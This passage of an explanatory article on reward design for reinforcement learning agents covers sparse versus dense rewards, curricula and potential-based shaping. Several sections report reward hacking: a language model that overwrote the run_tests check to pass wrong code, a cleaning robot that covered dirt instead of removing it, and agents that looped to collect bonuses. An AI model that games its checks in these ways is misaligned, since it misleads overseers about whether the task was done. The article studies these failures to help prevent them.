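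Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, ran a more detailed comparison on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a language model uses search tools to plan a trip. A plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement, including the traveller's budget and preferences and common-sense rules such as not inventing hotels. The researchers trained models of three sizes with four rewards:

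- The dense reward counted the share of checks passed, with extra credit for passing all the checks of one kind and for full success.
- The semi-sparse reward left out the credit for individual checks.
- The success-only reward paid for a fully correct plan and nothing else.
- The staged reward began as the dense one and changed to the success-only one during training.

| Model size (parameters) | Success before RL | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success-only | Staged |
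|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient for long tasks seems too strong. They base it on the success-only reward never being the best of the four, but that reward came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best design at the three model sizes. With 1,000 trips in the test, chance in the choice of trips alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. The results suggest that smaller models gain more from staged guidance, since the staged reward was best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest.

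The success-only reward probably did well here because the models could already succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned them on successful plans, which raised their success rates from about zero to the values in the table's second column. At those rates, with eight attempts per task, about 44%, 65% and 83% of groups would be mixed if all tasks were equally hard. Without the fine-tuning, almost no group would have been mixed.

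Wu and colleagues also tested how the training affected performance on seven question-answering benchmarks unrelated to travel. The largest model's average fell from 41.9% to 36.7% with the dense reward and to 38.7% with the success-only reward, but rose slightly to 42.9% with the semi-sparse reward. The researchers attribute the drop under the dense reward to overfitting to the travel task. For the smallest model, however, the average was higher with the dense reward (24.3%) than with the success-only reward (21.8%).

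Two models of similar size can also respond differently to the same change of reward. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. Their main reward gave credit for each paragraph in the right place, provided the answer used every paragraph exactly once. When they rewarded only a perfect order, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as with the main reward, but a Qwen model with 7 billion did significantly worse. Eight paragraphs can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so the Qwen model may have produced too few perfect answers to learn from. Xiao and colleagues likewise suspect that scarce rewards made its training unstable.

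Some incremental rewards take so much computation that they must help a great deal to be worthwhile. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested one that scores part of a solution by having the model complete it several times and counting how often the answer is right. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with a success-only reward. But the extra completions made up 91% of the text the model generated. When both runs generated the same amount of text, the success-only run made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the other, and finished 14.3 points ahead. After equal training time, it was 7.8 points ahead. This gap was smaller because generating text takes less time than training on it.

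*FLARE* (2026) reports the opposite result for coding agents. Adding scores from a reward model to the final pass-or-fail result improved performance on all four benchmarks. The versions with and without these scores made the same number of attempts, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the extra computing the reward model needs.

Other incremental rewards did harm. *RSPO* (2026) trained a model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with incremental rewards alone. The average reward rose throughout training, but the success rate rose at first and then fell. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a component that selects the database columns needed to answer a question. Rewarding only the exact set of columns improved the component by 2.7 points. Giving partial credit improved it by 0.8 points and left the whole system 1.5 points worse than before training. The researchers suspect that partial credit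 encouraged selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete.

The number of rewards isn't a good guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of possible moves that earn a reward. In a small maze, removing unrewarded moves one at a time raised the density, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often. They also trained agents that had to cooperate to get past lasers, with a reward the first time each agent crossed each laser. The agents learned best when the reward came immediately and less well when it came up to four steps later, though the density was the same. Designers should therefore measure the success rate directly, and if they add rewards, place them close to the steps the agent needs to learn.

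Pu and colleagues make the strongest recent claim for success-only rewards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps, often over dozens of turns. The model earned a reward only if it passed every test at the end. They used large groups, kept the hardest tasks in training and added a light KL penalty. The model gained more than 50 percentage points and reached 86.9% on the benchmark's normal test set, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026.

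Pu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers misread their own results. Some had found that hard tasks harmed training, and had removed them or added incremental rewards. But those researchers used groups of eight or fewer attempts, so most groups on hard tasks contained no success. When a group did contain one, that attempt dominated the update. With larger groups, Pu and colleagues say, the same tasks became the most useful. The leaderboard doesn't establish that the reward made the difference, because its entries also vary in base model, software and number of attempts. But the result does show that long tasks don't always require incremental rewards, provided that the agent sometimes succeeds and the designers can run enough attempts.

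### Success-only rewards can be exploited too

A reward for success alone is safe only if the agent can't fake success. The program that checks for success is a proxy for what the designers want, and an agent may learn to pass the check without doing the task.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding task with such a loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems from the website LeetCode, with 16 attempts per problem. The model earned 3 points if its code passed all the tests and 0.5 points if the code compiled. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests would check the solution. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests, that function replaced the real one, so the model could earn full reward for a wrong solution by writing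 a test that checked nothing. The researchers didn't prompt the model to do this or fine-tune it on examples.

They trained the model ten times with different random seeds, without trying to prevent the exploit. They counted a run as reward hacking mainly when exploits outnumbered correct solutions. On the standard problems, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, all ten runs ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, where it initially succeeded 49% of the time, six of the ten did, and reward hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Training for 800 steps instead of 400 barely changed the results, so the easier problems seem to have prevented the exploit from taking over in some runs rather than just delayed it.

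Wong and colleagues suggest that more correct answers in the rewards hold the exploit back. The GRPO formula shows how this could work. If *k* of the *G* attempts earn the reward, each of them gets an advantage of

√((*G* − *k*) / *k*)

Suppose one attempt uses the exploit and the other 15 fail. The exploit has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and the update makes only the exploit more likely. Now suppose that eight of the other attempts solve the problem honestly and seven fail. Nine attempts earn the reward, so each has an advantage of √(7/9), or about 0.9. The update reinforces the exploit less than a quarter as strongly as before, and it reinforces each honest solution as strongly as the exploit. The half point for compiling makes no difference if every attempt compiles, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

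Easier problems don't remove the incentive to exploit, since the exploit still has a positive advantage in every mixed group. They make the exploit spread more slowly and let honest solutions spread alongside it. This may be enough if the model becomes good at the task before it tries the exploit often, but it wasn't in six of the ten runs.

Wong and colleagues also tested partial credit, rewarding the share of tests passed instead of requiring all of them, but just as much reward hacking developed in the end. Honest attempts that fell short now earned some reward, which raised the average in a group and gave the first exploits a smaller advantage. Reward hacking took over slightly later, but the delay wasn't statistically significant. The exploit still earned the maximum reward, so partial credit didn't remove the incentive to use it.

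An unreliable check can also change behaviour in minor ways. In the experiments by Singh, Chen and colleagues, the model was supposed to put its final answer in a box, but the checking program also accepted the last number in an unboxed solution. During training, the model gradually stopped boxing its answers. Accepting only boxed answers fixed this without reducing accuracy.

### Raising the success rate without changing the reward

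If success is too rare, designers can change the problems or the starting policy and leave the reward alone. For example, if they can set the first nine digits of the ten-digit lock correctly, the agent needs at most two tries to find the last digit. They then set only the first eight, and the agent, which now knows the last digit, needs at most two tries to find the ninth. Continuing this way, it learns the whole code in at most twenty tries. This is as fast as giving a point for every correct digit, but the agent is rewarded only for opening the lock, so there are no extra points to exploit.

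A sequence of problems from easy to hard is called a curriculum. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether one helps on a task that involves finding a path through a graph, where their language model never succeeded at first. They tried methods such as dense rewards, incentives for varied answers and better ways of assigning credit to steps, but none worked. When they added easier versions of the problem to the training set, the model eventually learned the hard version too, without any change to the learning algorithm.

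One likely reason dense rewards failed where they should help most is that many of them depend on success themselves. A method that scores a step by how often the model goes on to reach the right answer gives every step zero if the model never gets there. The points for correct digits in the lock example don't have this problem, because the designers know which digits are right.

Training on a mixture of difficulties seems to work better than training on easy problems alone. In the TravelPlanner study, Wu and colleagues used the staged reward to train the 3-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of 1,000 problems. Its success rate was 45.3% after training on the easy set, 41.1% after the medium set, 25.9% after the hard set and 49.9% after a mixture of all three. The model succeeded too rarely on the hard set to learn even the common-sense rules. On the easy set it learned those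 rules but got little practice in meeting several requirements at once.

Designers can also choose problems automatically during training. The *DAPO* filter discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, but only after the model has generated them. In *Where Groups Split* (2026), Singh, Chen and colleagues instead trained a small predictor to estimate the model's success rate on each problem beforehand. They mostly chose problems with estimates near one half, where mixed groups are most likely. This improved accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another for the same amount of generated text. These gains are small, and standard GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them.

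Demonstrations raise the success rate by giving the agent a better starting policy. Wu and colleagues had a stronger model plan trips, kept 1,198 successful attempts and fine-tuned their own models to imitate them. They kept this stage small so that the models would still try different approaches in the reinforcement learning that followed.

In robotics, a teacher can also guide the agent during training. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) trained robot policies with help from a large general-purpose model. PPO alone could learn some tasks with dense rewards but failed at the same tasks with success-only rewards. The policies trained with a teacher did better than PPO alone on all six tasks tested with success-only rewards. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) made robot tasks ten times longer and found that even occasional advice from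 the teacher made learning much faster. These methods still need a source of demonstrations, though, and if the demonstrator uses an exploit, the agent will learn it.

Hindsight relabelling helps an agent learn more from failed attempts. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) for agents that receive a goal along with each task. Suppose a robot is supposed to push a puck to point A but pushes it to point B. The attempt earns no reward for the original goal. The method stores the attempt a second time as if the goal had been B, so the second copy counts as a success. The agent learns how to reach B, and as it collects examples for many different goals, it becomes better at reaching A.

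The researchers first tested the method on a task where the agent had to turn a string of bits into a given target by flipping one bit at a time. Their agent could handle strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 bits with it. They also tried rewarding a robot arm for bringing an object closer to its target. The arm failed to learn any of the tasks with the distance-based rewards they tested, but it did learn with success-only rewards and relabelling.

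Relabelling works only if a failure at one goal is a success at another goal worth learning. It wouldn't help with a lock whose code is secret, since learning to enter other codes doesn't reveal the right one. And a wrong proof of one theorem usually isn't a correct proof of another. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from attempts at a different goal, whereas standard GRPO learns from fresh attempts at the task it is scoring.

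### Novelty bonuses

Designers sometimes encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. This may lead it to a success it would never have found by acting at random. But a novelty bonus is an added reward, so unlike a curriculum or a demonstration, it can give the agent something new to exploit.

The simplest exploration bonus uses a count of the agent's visits to each state and shrinks with each visit. In large environments, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, designers often train a second network to predict what the agent will observe, and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. Familiar places become predictable and stop earning a bonus, so the agent moves on. Molinghen and Lenaerts note that such bonuses have worked very well in environments with rare rewards but don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

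The standard example of what can go wrong is the noisy television. An agent that earns rewards for prediction errors can collect them forever by watching random static, because static is never predictable. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly than it did without the television.

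Burda and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in another paper that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Their second network predicts the output of a fixed, randomly chosen function of what the agent currently sees, so the bonus no longer depends on predicting what will happen next. The method did very well on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with few rewards. But once the agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it spent its time near dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. These moments are hard to survive, so they remained rare in the agent's experience and kept earning the bonus.

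## Adding hints that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Designers can reward an agent using what they know about the task, which a novelty bonus does not use. For example, if they know how far a robot's hand is from a door handle, or a vehicle from its destination, they can reward the agent for getting closer.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It had to learn to balance and to steer towards the goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on every lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

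### What a loop is worth

Suppose each lap takes ten steps and earns a bonus of 1, the first bonus comes at once, and γ = 0.99. An agent that circles forever has a return of

1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 10.5

A prize of 10 for reaching the goal is worth less than this, even if the agent could collect it immediately. Riding a few laps and then finishing is also worse than riding forever. One more lap earns 1, while the delay reduces the value of the prize by only 0.96, from 10 to 9.04. The agent faces the same trade-off after every lap, so the best policy never finishes.

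A prize of 11 would be enough to beat circling if the goal were right beside the agent. If the goal is 100 steps away, discounting reduces the prize to 37% of its value, so it would have to be about 29 (ignoring any bonuses on the way). With γ = 0.999, circling is worth about 100. Without discounting, the value of circling has no limit, and no finite prize is large enough.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer. Its designers want it to score goals but also reward it for touching the ball, and those rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring. For a bicycle with a bonus for balancing, the slides suggest adjusting the relative sizes of the rewards, but call this tricky in practice. The right sizes depend on the discount factor, the distance to the goal and the length of the loop in which the agent repeatedly collects the bonus.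 Designers may not know about that loop until the agent finds it.

### Rewarding the change in a score

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle agent for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how much to charge. The designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, for how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could rise as the distance to the goal falls. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its original reward plus

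F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Researchers call this potential-based shaping. The agent earns reward for an increase in potential, not for having a high potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which covers walking humanoid robots, compares it with direct shaping, where the agent receives the potential Φ itself at every step. An agent that stays in a state with a potential of 5 earns 5 points per step with direct shaping, but nothing for staying with potential-based shaping and no discounting.

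In the faulty version of the ten-digit lock, the agent earned a point whenever a digit changed from wrong to right and lost nothing when the digit changed back. Let Φ instead be the number of correct digits, falling to 0 when the lock opens and the episode ends. Without discounting, the agent now earns a point for correcting a digit and loses a point for spoiling one, so flipping one digit back and forth for a hundred steps earns 0 points instead of 50. An agent that takes the direct route earns 9 points for the first nine digits. The last flip earns the prize of 10 but loses those 9 points, because Φ falls from 9 to 0. The total is 10, the same as without hints.

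Flipping digits and opening the lock only on the hundredth step used to be the best plan, with 65 points. It now earns 10, the same as the direct route. The two tie because the original reward, without discounting, doesn't depend on speed. With γ below 1, the direct route earns more.

### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards. For an episode of *n* steps that visits the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the discounted sum is

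[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)]

The agent gains γΦ(*s*₁) when it arrives at *s*₁ and loses γΦ(*s*₁) when it leaves. The same goes for every state in the middle of the episode. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, because everything between its ends cancels:

total shaping reward = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks towards 0.

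For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the agent pass through states with potentials 2, 5, 4 and 0. Its shaping rewards are 2.5, −1.4 and −4. After discounting they are 2.5, −1.26 and −3.24, which add up to −2, the negative of the starting potential. Any other route from the same start to an end state with a potential of 0 gives the same total.

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount:

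J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the start varies at random, the change is the average of −Φ(*s*₀), which is still the same for every policy, so a policy that was 3 points better than another remains 3 points better. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the paper that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as the best ones. If the original reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, as the hackability theorem requires, the shaped reward does too.

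A loop is a special case of the same sum. If the agent leaves a state *s* and returns to it after *n* steps, its shaping reward for the loop is

(γⁿ − 1)Φ(*s*)

Since γⁿ is at most 1, the agent never gains extra reward from the hints by riding in a circle if the starting state's potential is zero or positive. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step lap from a state with a potential of 5 loses about 0.48.

Many designers use negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, which can let a loop earn a positive reward. A ten-step lap that starts and ends 50 metres from the goal earns about 4.8. But an agent that circles forever collects 50 points of shaping reward in total, the same as an agent that rides to the goal, so the original reward still determines which policy is better.

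### Whether other hints are safe

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that if an added reward for moving between states isn't potential-based, it makes a worse policy score best in some task.

Without discounting, loops make this easy to see. If the added rewards around every possible loop sum to zero, every route between two given states earns the same total added reward, and the designer can use these totals to define a potential. If a loop has a positive total, as the bicycle's did, then in some task the agent earns more by repeating the loop than by finishing. If the total is negative, there is a task in which the agent should follow the loop but the added reward stops it from doing so.

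The converse applies when designers want a guarantee without knowing the environment's details. Ng and colleagues say that other changes may be harmful "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues' proof uses a strong assumption about the environment's transitions, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse from weaker assumptions in 2022. The notes also trace the basic invariance result to Porteus in 1975.

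For a known task, potential-based hints aren't the only safe ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. One simple kind is a penalty for something that no best policy ever does. If every best route for the bicycle already avoids a certain wall, a penalty for hitting the wall can't change which routes are best. But the designer has to be sure that those routes avoid the wall, which isn't necessary with a potential-based hint.

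### A potential as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation of why these hints do no lasting harm. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(*s*,*a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate at the next state. The designer chooses the starting estimates, which are often zero.

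Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, and the other receives only the original rewards but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(*s*) for every action in state *s*. He proved that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts.

A single update shows why. Suppose γ is 0.9, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and the agent moves from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 5, with no original reward. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its estimate for the first state rises by 1.25. The other learner receives no shaping reward and starts with the potentials, 2 and 5, as its estimates. Its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is 2.5 above its estimate for the first state, so that estimate also rises by 1.25. The two learners'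 estimates for the first state still differ by 2, the potential of that state.

This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. Almost all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates in a state, so the two learners behave identically under these rules. Wiewiora's result also applies to Sarsa, the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

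For Q-learning, potential-based shaping is therefore another way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge into the starting estimates. The potential is a first guess about how good each state is, and the agent corrects it as it learns. When the estimates fit in a table, Wiewiora recommended setting their starting values directly. He thought shaping might still help with continuous states, or when an agent can represent its state only roughly.

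The ideal guess for each state would be the highest return the agent can get from it. After shaping, the best action in any state would have a value of 0 and every worse action a negative value, so the agent could pick the best action without looking ahead. A designer who knew these returns would have little need to train an agent, but a rough approximation may be good enough.

Ng and colleagues tested two such approximations in a square grid, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one and lost a point per step. Each attempted move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The first potential was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the points the agent would still lose. The second was half the first.

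In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Let *t* be an estimate of the total number of steps and *k* the number of flags collected so far. The potential was

Φ = −*t* · (5 − *k* − 0.5) / 5

This treats the task as five equal legs and assumes the agent is halfway through the current one. If *t* is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent can't earn the 8 points twice, because the state records which flags it has collected. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance and on subgoals could substantially reduce learning time.

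A poor guess can have the opposite effect, and an online textbook from the University of Queensland warns that potential-based shaping may lengthen training as well as shorten it. According to Wiewiora, one reason is the agent's starting value estimates. If they are below the true values, the agent may take time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates it hasn't yet lowered.

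Better learning algorithms can also make the hint unnecessary. About twenty years after the bicycle experiments, other researchers trained a single agent to steer much the same simulated bicycle to a target without shaping.

### How an episode ends

The proof works only if every final state has a potential of 0. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) remains, and it depends on where the episode ended. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a platform, and the episode also ends if the robot falls into a ditch beside it. If the ditch has a potential of 5 because it is close to the platform, and the platform has a potential of 0, then without discounting the robot gets a higher total reward by falling into the ditch. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) credits the zero-potential condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

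Setting the last potential to 0 takes back the reward for getting close to the goal. This step is easy to overlook when a time limit ends the episode. Without it, an agent that is close to the goal when time runs out keeps that reward, and the hint becomes partial credit, which can change the best policy.

Taking back the hint reward when the episode ends can make success look bad to the agent for a while. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and the state just before it has a potential of 5, the successful step earns 1 − 5 = −4. An agent that considers the whole episode isn't misled, but its estimates may not yet do that early in training. Müller and Kudenko therefore keep their potential below 0.9 when success earns 1, so that a successful step always has a positive reward.

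### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time, provided each state's potential still cancels in the sum. If a state has a potential of 4 when the agent arrives, the designers must subtract 4 when it leaves, even if they have since raised the potential to 7. Subtracting 7 would leave a net loss of 3, and subtracting a lowered potential would leave a gain that the agent might learn to collect.

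Müller and Kudenko train their agent on a store of past steps. Whenever they update the potential, they recalculate the shaping rewards for the whole store, so that every stored step uses the same version of the potential.

### Learners that don't look far enough ahead

The guarantee concerns returns over whole episodes, and a limited learner may never find the policy with the highest return. For example, suppose a U-shaped wall stands between an agent and its goal, with the opening towards the agent, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The agent walks into the U because the potential rises all the way to the bottom. To get out, it has to move away from the goal and lose shaping reward. These losses and gains cancel over the whole route. But an agent that plans only five steps ahead, and counts only the rewards within those steps, compares plans by their total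 shaping reward, γ⁵Φ(*s*₅) − Φ(*s*₀), so it may stay at the bottom of the U.

An accurate potential helps the same agent because it stands in for the part of the future the agent can't see. But some limited learners need a reward that changes the ranking of policies. Sorg and colleagues' forgetful bird, for example, needed a reward for variety.

### Faults in the original reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward even if that ranking is wrong. In CoastRunners, a potential based on progress around the course might have helped the boat explore the track, but circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race.

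*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested such a case on a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. A simulated robot could vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt raised the reward as much as removing it. The designer's true measure was the number of patches delivered to the bin. Because so few cells affected the reward, Osei added a potential based on the robot's distance to the nearest dirt, or to the bin if it was carrying any.

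After 500 training episodes, the sensor counted 23 of a possible 24 cells as clean, but the robot had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. In tests across 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and one that delivered dirt scored 23.9. Shaping leaves the difference between two policies' scores unchanged, so no potential could have made delivering dirt score higher than covering it. The robot delivered two patches only after Osei added demonstrations and changed the reward itself, with penalties for covering dirt and for still carrying some at the end.

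### Answers that earn a single score

The cancellation also limits what potential-based shaping can do for language models. Training often scores each finished answer by the undiscounted sum of its rewards. Let Φ be a score for the text so far, set to 0 once the answer is finished. The shaping rewards for any answer then add up to −Φ(prompt). All attempts at a prompt start from the same text, so shaping changes their totals by the same amount.

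GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so lowering every reward by the same amount has no effect. In the earlier group of eight answers, two of them right, a prompt potential of 0.2 changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and −0.2, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, each earns −0.2 and every advantage is still 0, so the hint has no effect where it would be most useful.

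Shaping can therefore help only if training gives credit to each step separately, and even then its effect depends on which rewards count towards each step. If a step gets credit for everything from there to the end of the answer, its total is the final reward minus Φ(*s*), where *s* is the text before the step. Φ(*s*) is the same whichever step the model takes next, so it acts as a baseline, which can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change them on average. To learn from failed attempts, training has to give more weight to the rewards that come soon after a step. Methods that reward the difference between successive step scores do this. A step that raises the potential then gets credit for the rise, and later losses don't fully cancel it. But a model that learns only from the next change in potential will learn to raise the potential even when that doesn't improve the final reward,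 so the guarantee no longer protects against a badly chosen potential.

Mixing discount factors causes a different problem. If the shaping formula uses γ = 0.99 but training adds up the rewards without discounting, the potentials no longer cancel completely, and each intermediate state reduces the total reward by 1% of that state's potential. An answer with 500 steps and a potential of 0.5 throughout would lose about 2.5 points, which outweighs a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training would then unintentionally favour shorter answers.

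### Potentials from a vision-language model

Writing a good potential by hand requires knowledge of the task and often access to exact positions in a simulator. Müller and Kudenko instead derived theirs from a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. They showed the model pairs of images from the agent's attempts, described the goal in a sentence, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a smaller network to score each image in line with these answers, and used the score as the potential.

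They tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, four from the Meta-World benchmark and three from the Franka Kitchen benchmark. The original reward was 1 for every step an object spent in its target position, and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the agent soon learned the task in runs where it happened to reach the target, but in many runs it never did. Adding the potential sped up learning on every task, though only slightly on two.

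For comparison, Müller and Kudenko also added the learned score directly to the original reward, following an earlier method called RL-VLM-F. The table shows the five tasks on which the model's answers were better than chance.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Score added directly | Score used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 75.3% | Helped | Helped |
| Turning on a burner | 70.2% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
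| Switching on a light | 60.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Pressing a button | 59.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Opening a window | 54.7% | Helped | Helped |

The accuracy of the comparisons doesn't predict when the direct reward did harm. It failed with 70.2% of comparisons correct and worked with 54.7%. Which mistakes the model makes probably matters more, since a few states scored too high can be enough to attract the agent. On the button task, the agent reached the best policy sooner with the potential than with a hand-written reward that used exact positions. Like the direct reward, the hand-written one wasn't potential-based, and Müller and Kudenko say that it can lead to worse policies.

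On the other two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model's comparisons were no better than chance. Adding the potential still improved results slightly over the original reward.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model on the door task with simulated answers of known accuracy, and trained 20 agents at each level. More accurate answers led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% upwards. When every answer was wrong, the potential steered the agents away from the goal, and they tended to do worse at first. They eventually learned the task and did better than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the misleading hints made the agents explore more. The tasks were short and had a reliable check for success, and most results come from five runs per method, so the results don't show how much such potentials would help on longer tasks.

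### Potentials from a language model

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a similar method for text. A language model splits a task into subgoals, then rates how close the agent is to completing the current one on a scale from 0 to 1. They use this rating as the potential and argue that the ratings can't change the best policy, however wrong they are.

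Their formula doesn't quite support this. It computes each shaping reward with the current subgoal and then switches to the next one. If the subgoal is to pick up a key, the score rises from 0 to 1 as the agent does so. The next subgoal is to open a door, and its score starts at 0, but the formula never subtracts the point gained for the key. The agent therefore keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes. This matters because the language model often lists unnecessary subgoals. On 20 test tasks, its plans averaged 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the reference solutions, and an agent might earn more by completing them than by going straight to the goal.

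The designers could restore the cancellation by using the new subgoal's score for the state the agent arrives in. They would then also want to add the number of completed subgoals to the potential, much as Ng and colleagues did with the flags. Otherwise, the agent would be penalised for completing a subgoal.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim by calculation on a three-state task, where the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried. None of these potentials involved subgoals, so the check couldn't reveal the problem. The check also seems to have left a nonzero potential on the final state. A potential of 1 everywhere lowered the best return from 0.9 to 0.71, but the return would have fallen to −0.1 if the final state's potential had been set to 0. This didn't change the best policy in the four cases tried, but a potential of −100 on the final state and 0 elsewhere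 would make waiting forever (worth −1) better than finishing (worth −80.1).

There is no evidence yet on whether the method speeds up learning. Scoring every step would have taken weeks on the researchers' hardware, so they switched the shaping off in their one training experiment.

Hounwanou and colleagues contrast their approach with Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes a program that computes the reward. Such a program can reward any behaviour, including going around in a loop, so a mistake in it can change the best policy. But it can also define a task that has no reward yet. A potential can't do this, because if the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return after shaping. Designers can therefore tolerate a bad potential much better than a bad generated reward, but only if they already have a reward that identifies success.

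## Giving partial credit and milestone bonuses

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacking, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack a brick. The researchers therefore added rewards for earlier stages. On each step, the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for having stacked it.

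These stage rewards weren't enough either. The arm learned to grasp a brick, but it learned to stack only when the researchers also rewarded it for moving its fingers closer to the brick and then moving the held brick closer to the other one.

The arm found several exploits. In the one Krakovna and colleagues later described, it flipped the brick over because its reward depended on the height of the brick's underside. In other runs, it gripped the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking, or held it and never stacked it. Popov and colleagues explain that the arm would have lost the grasping reward before it started earning the stacking reward.

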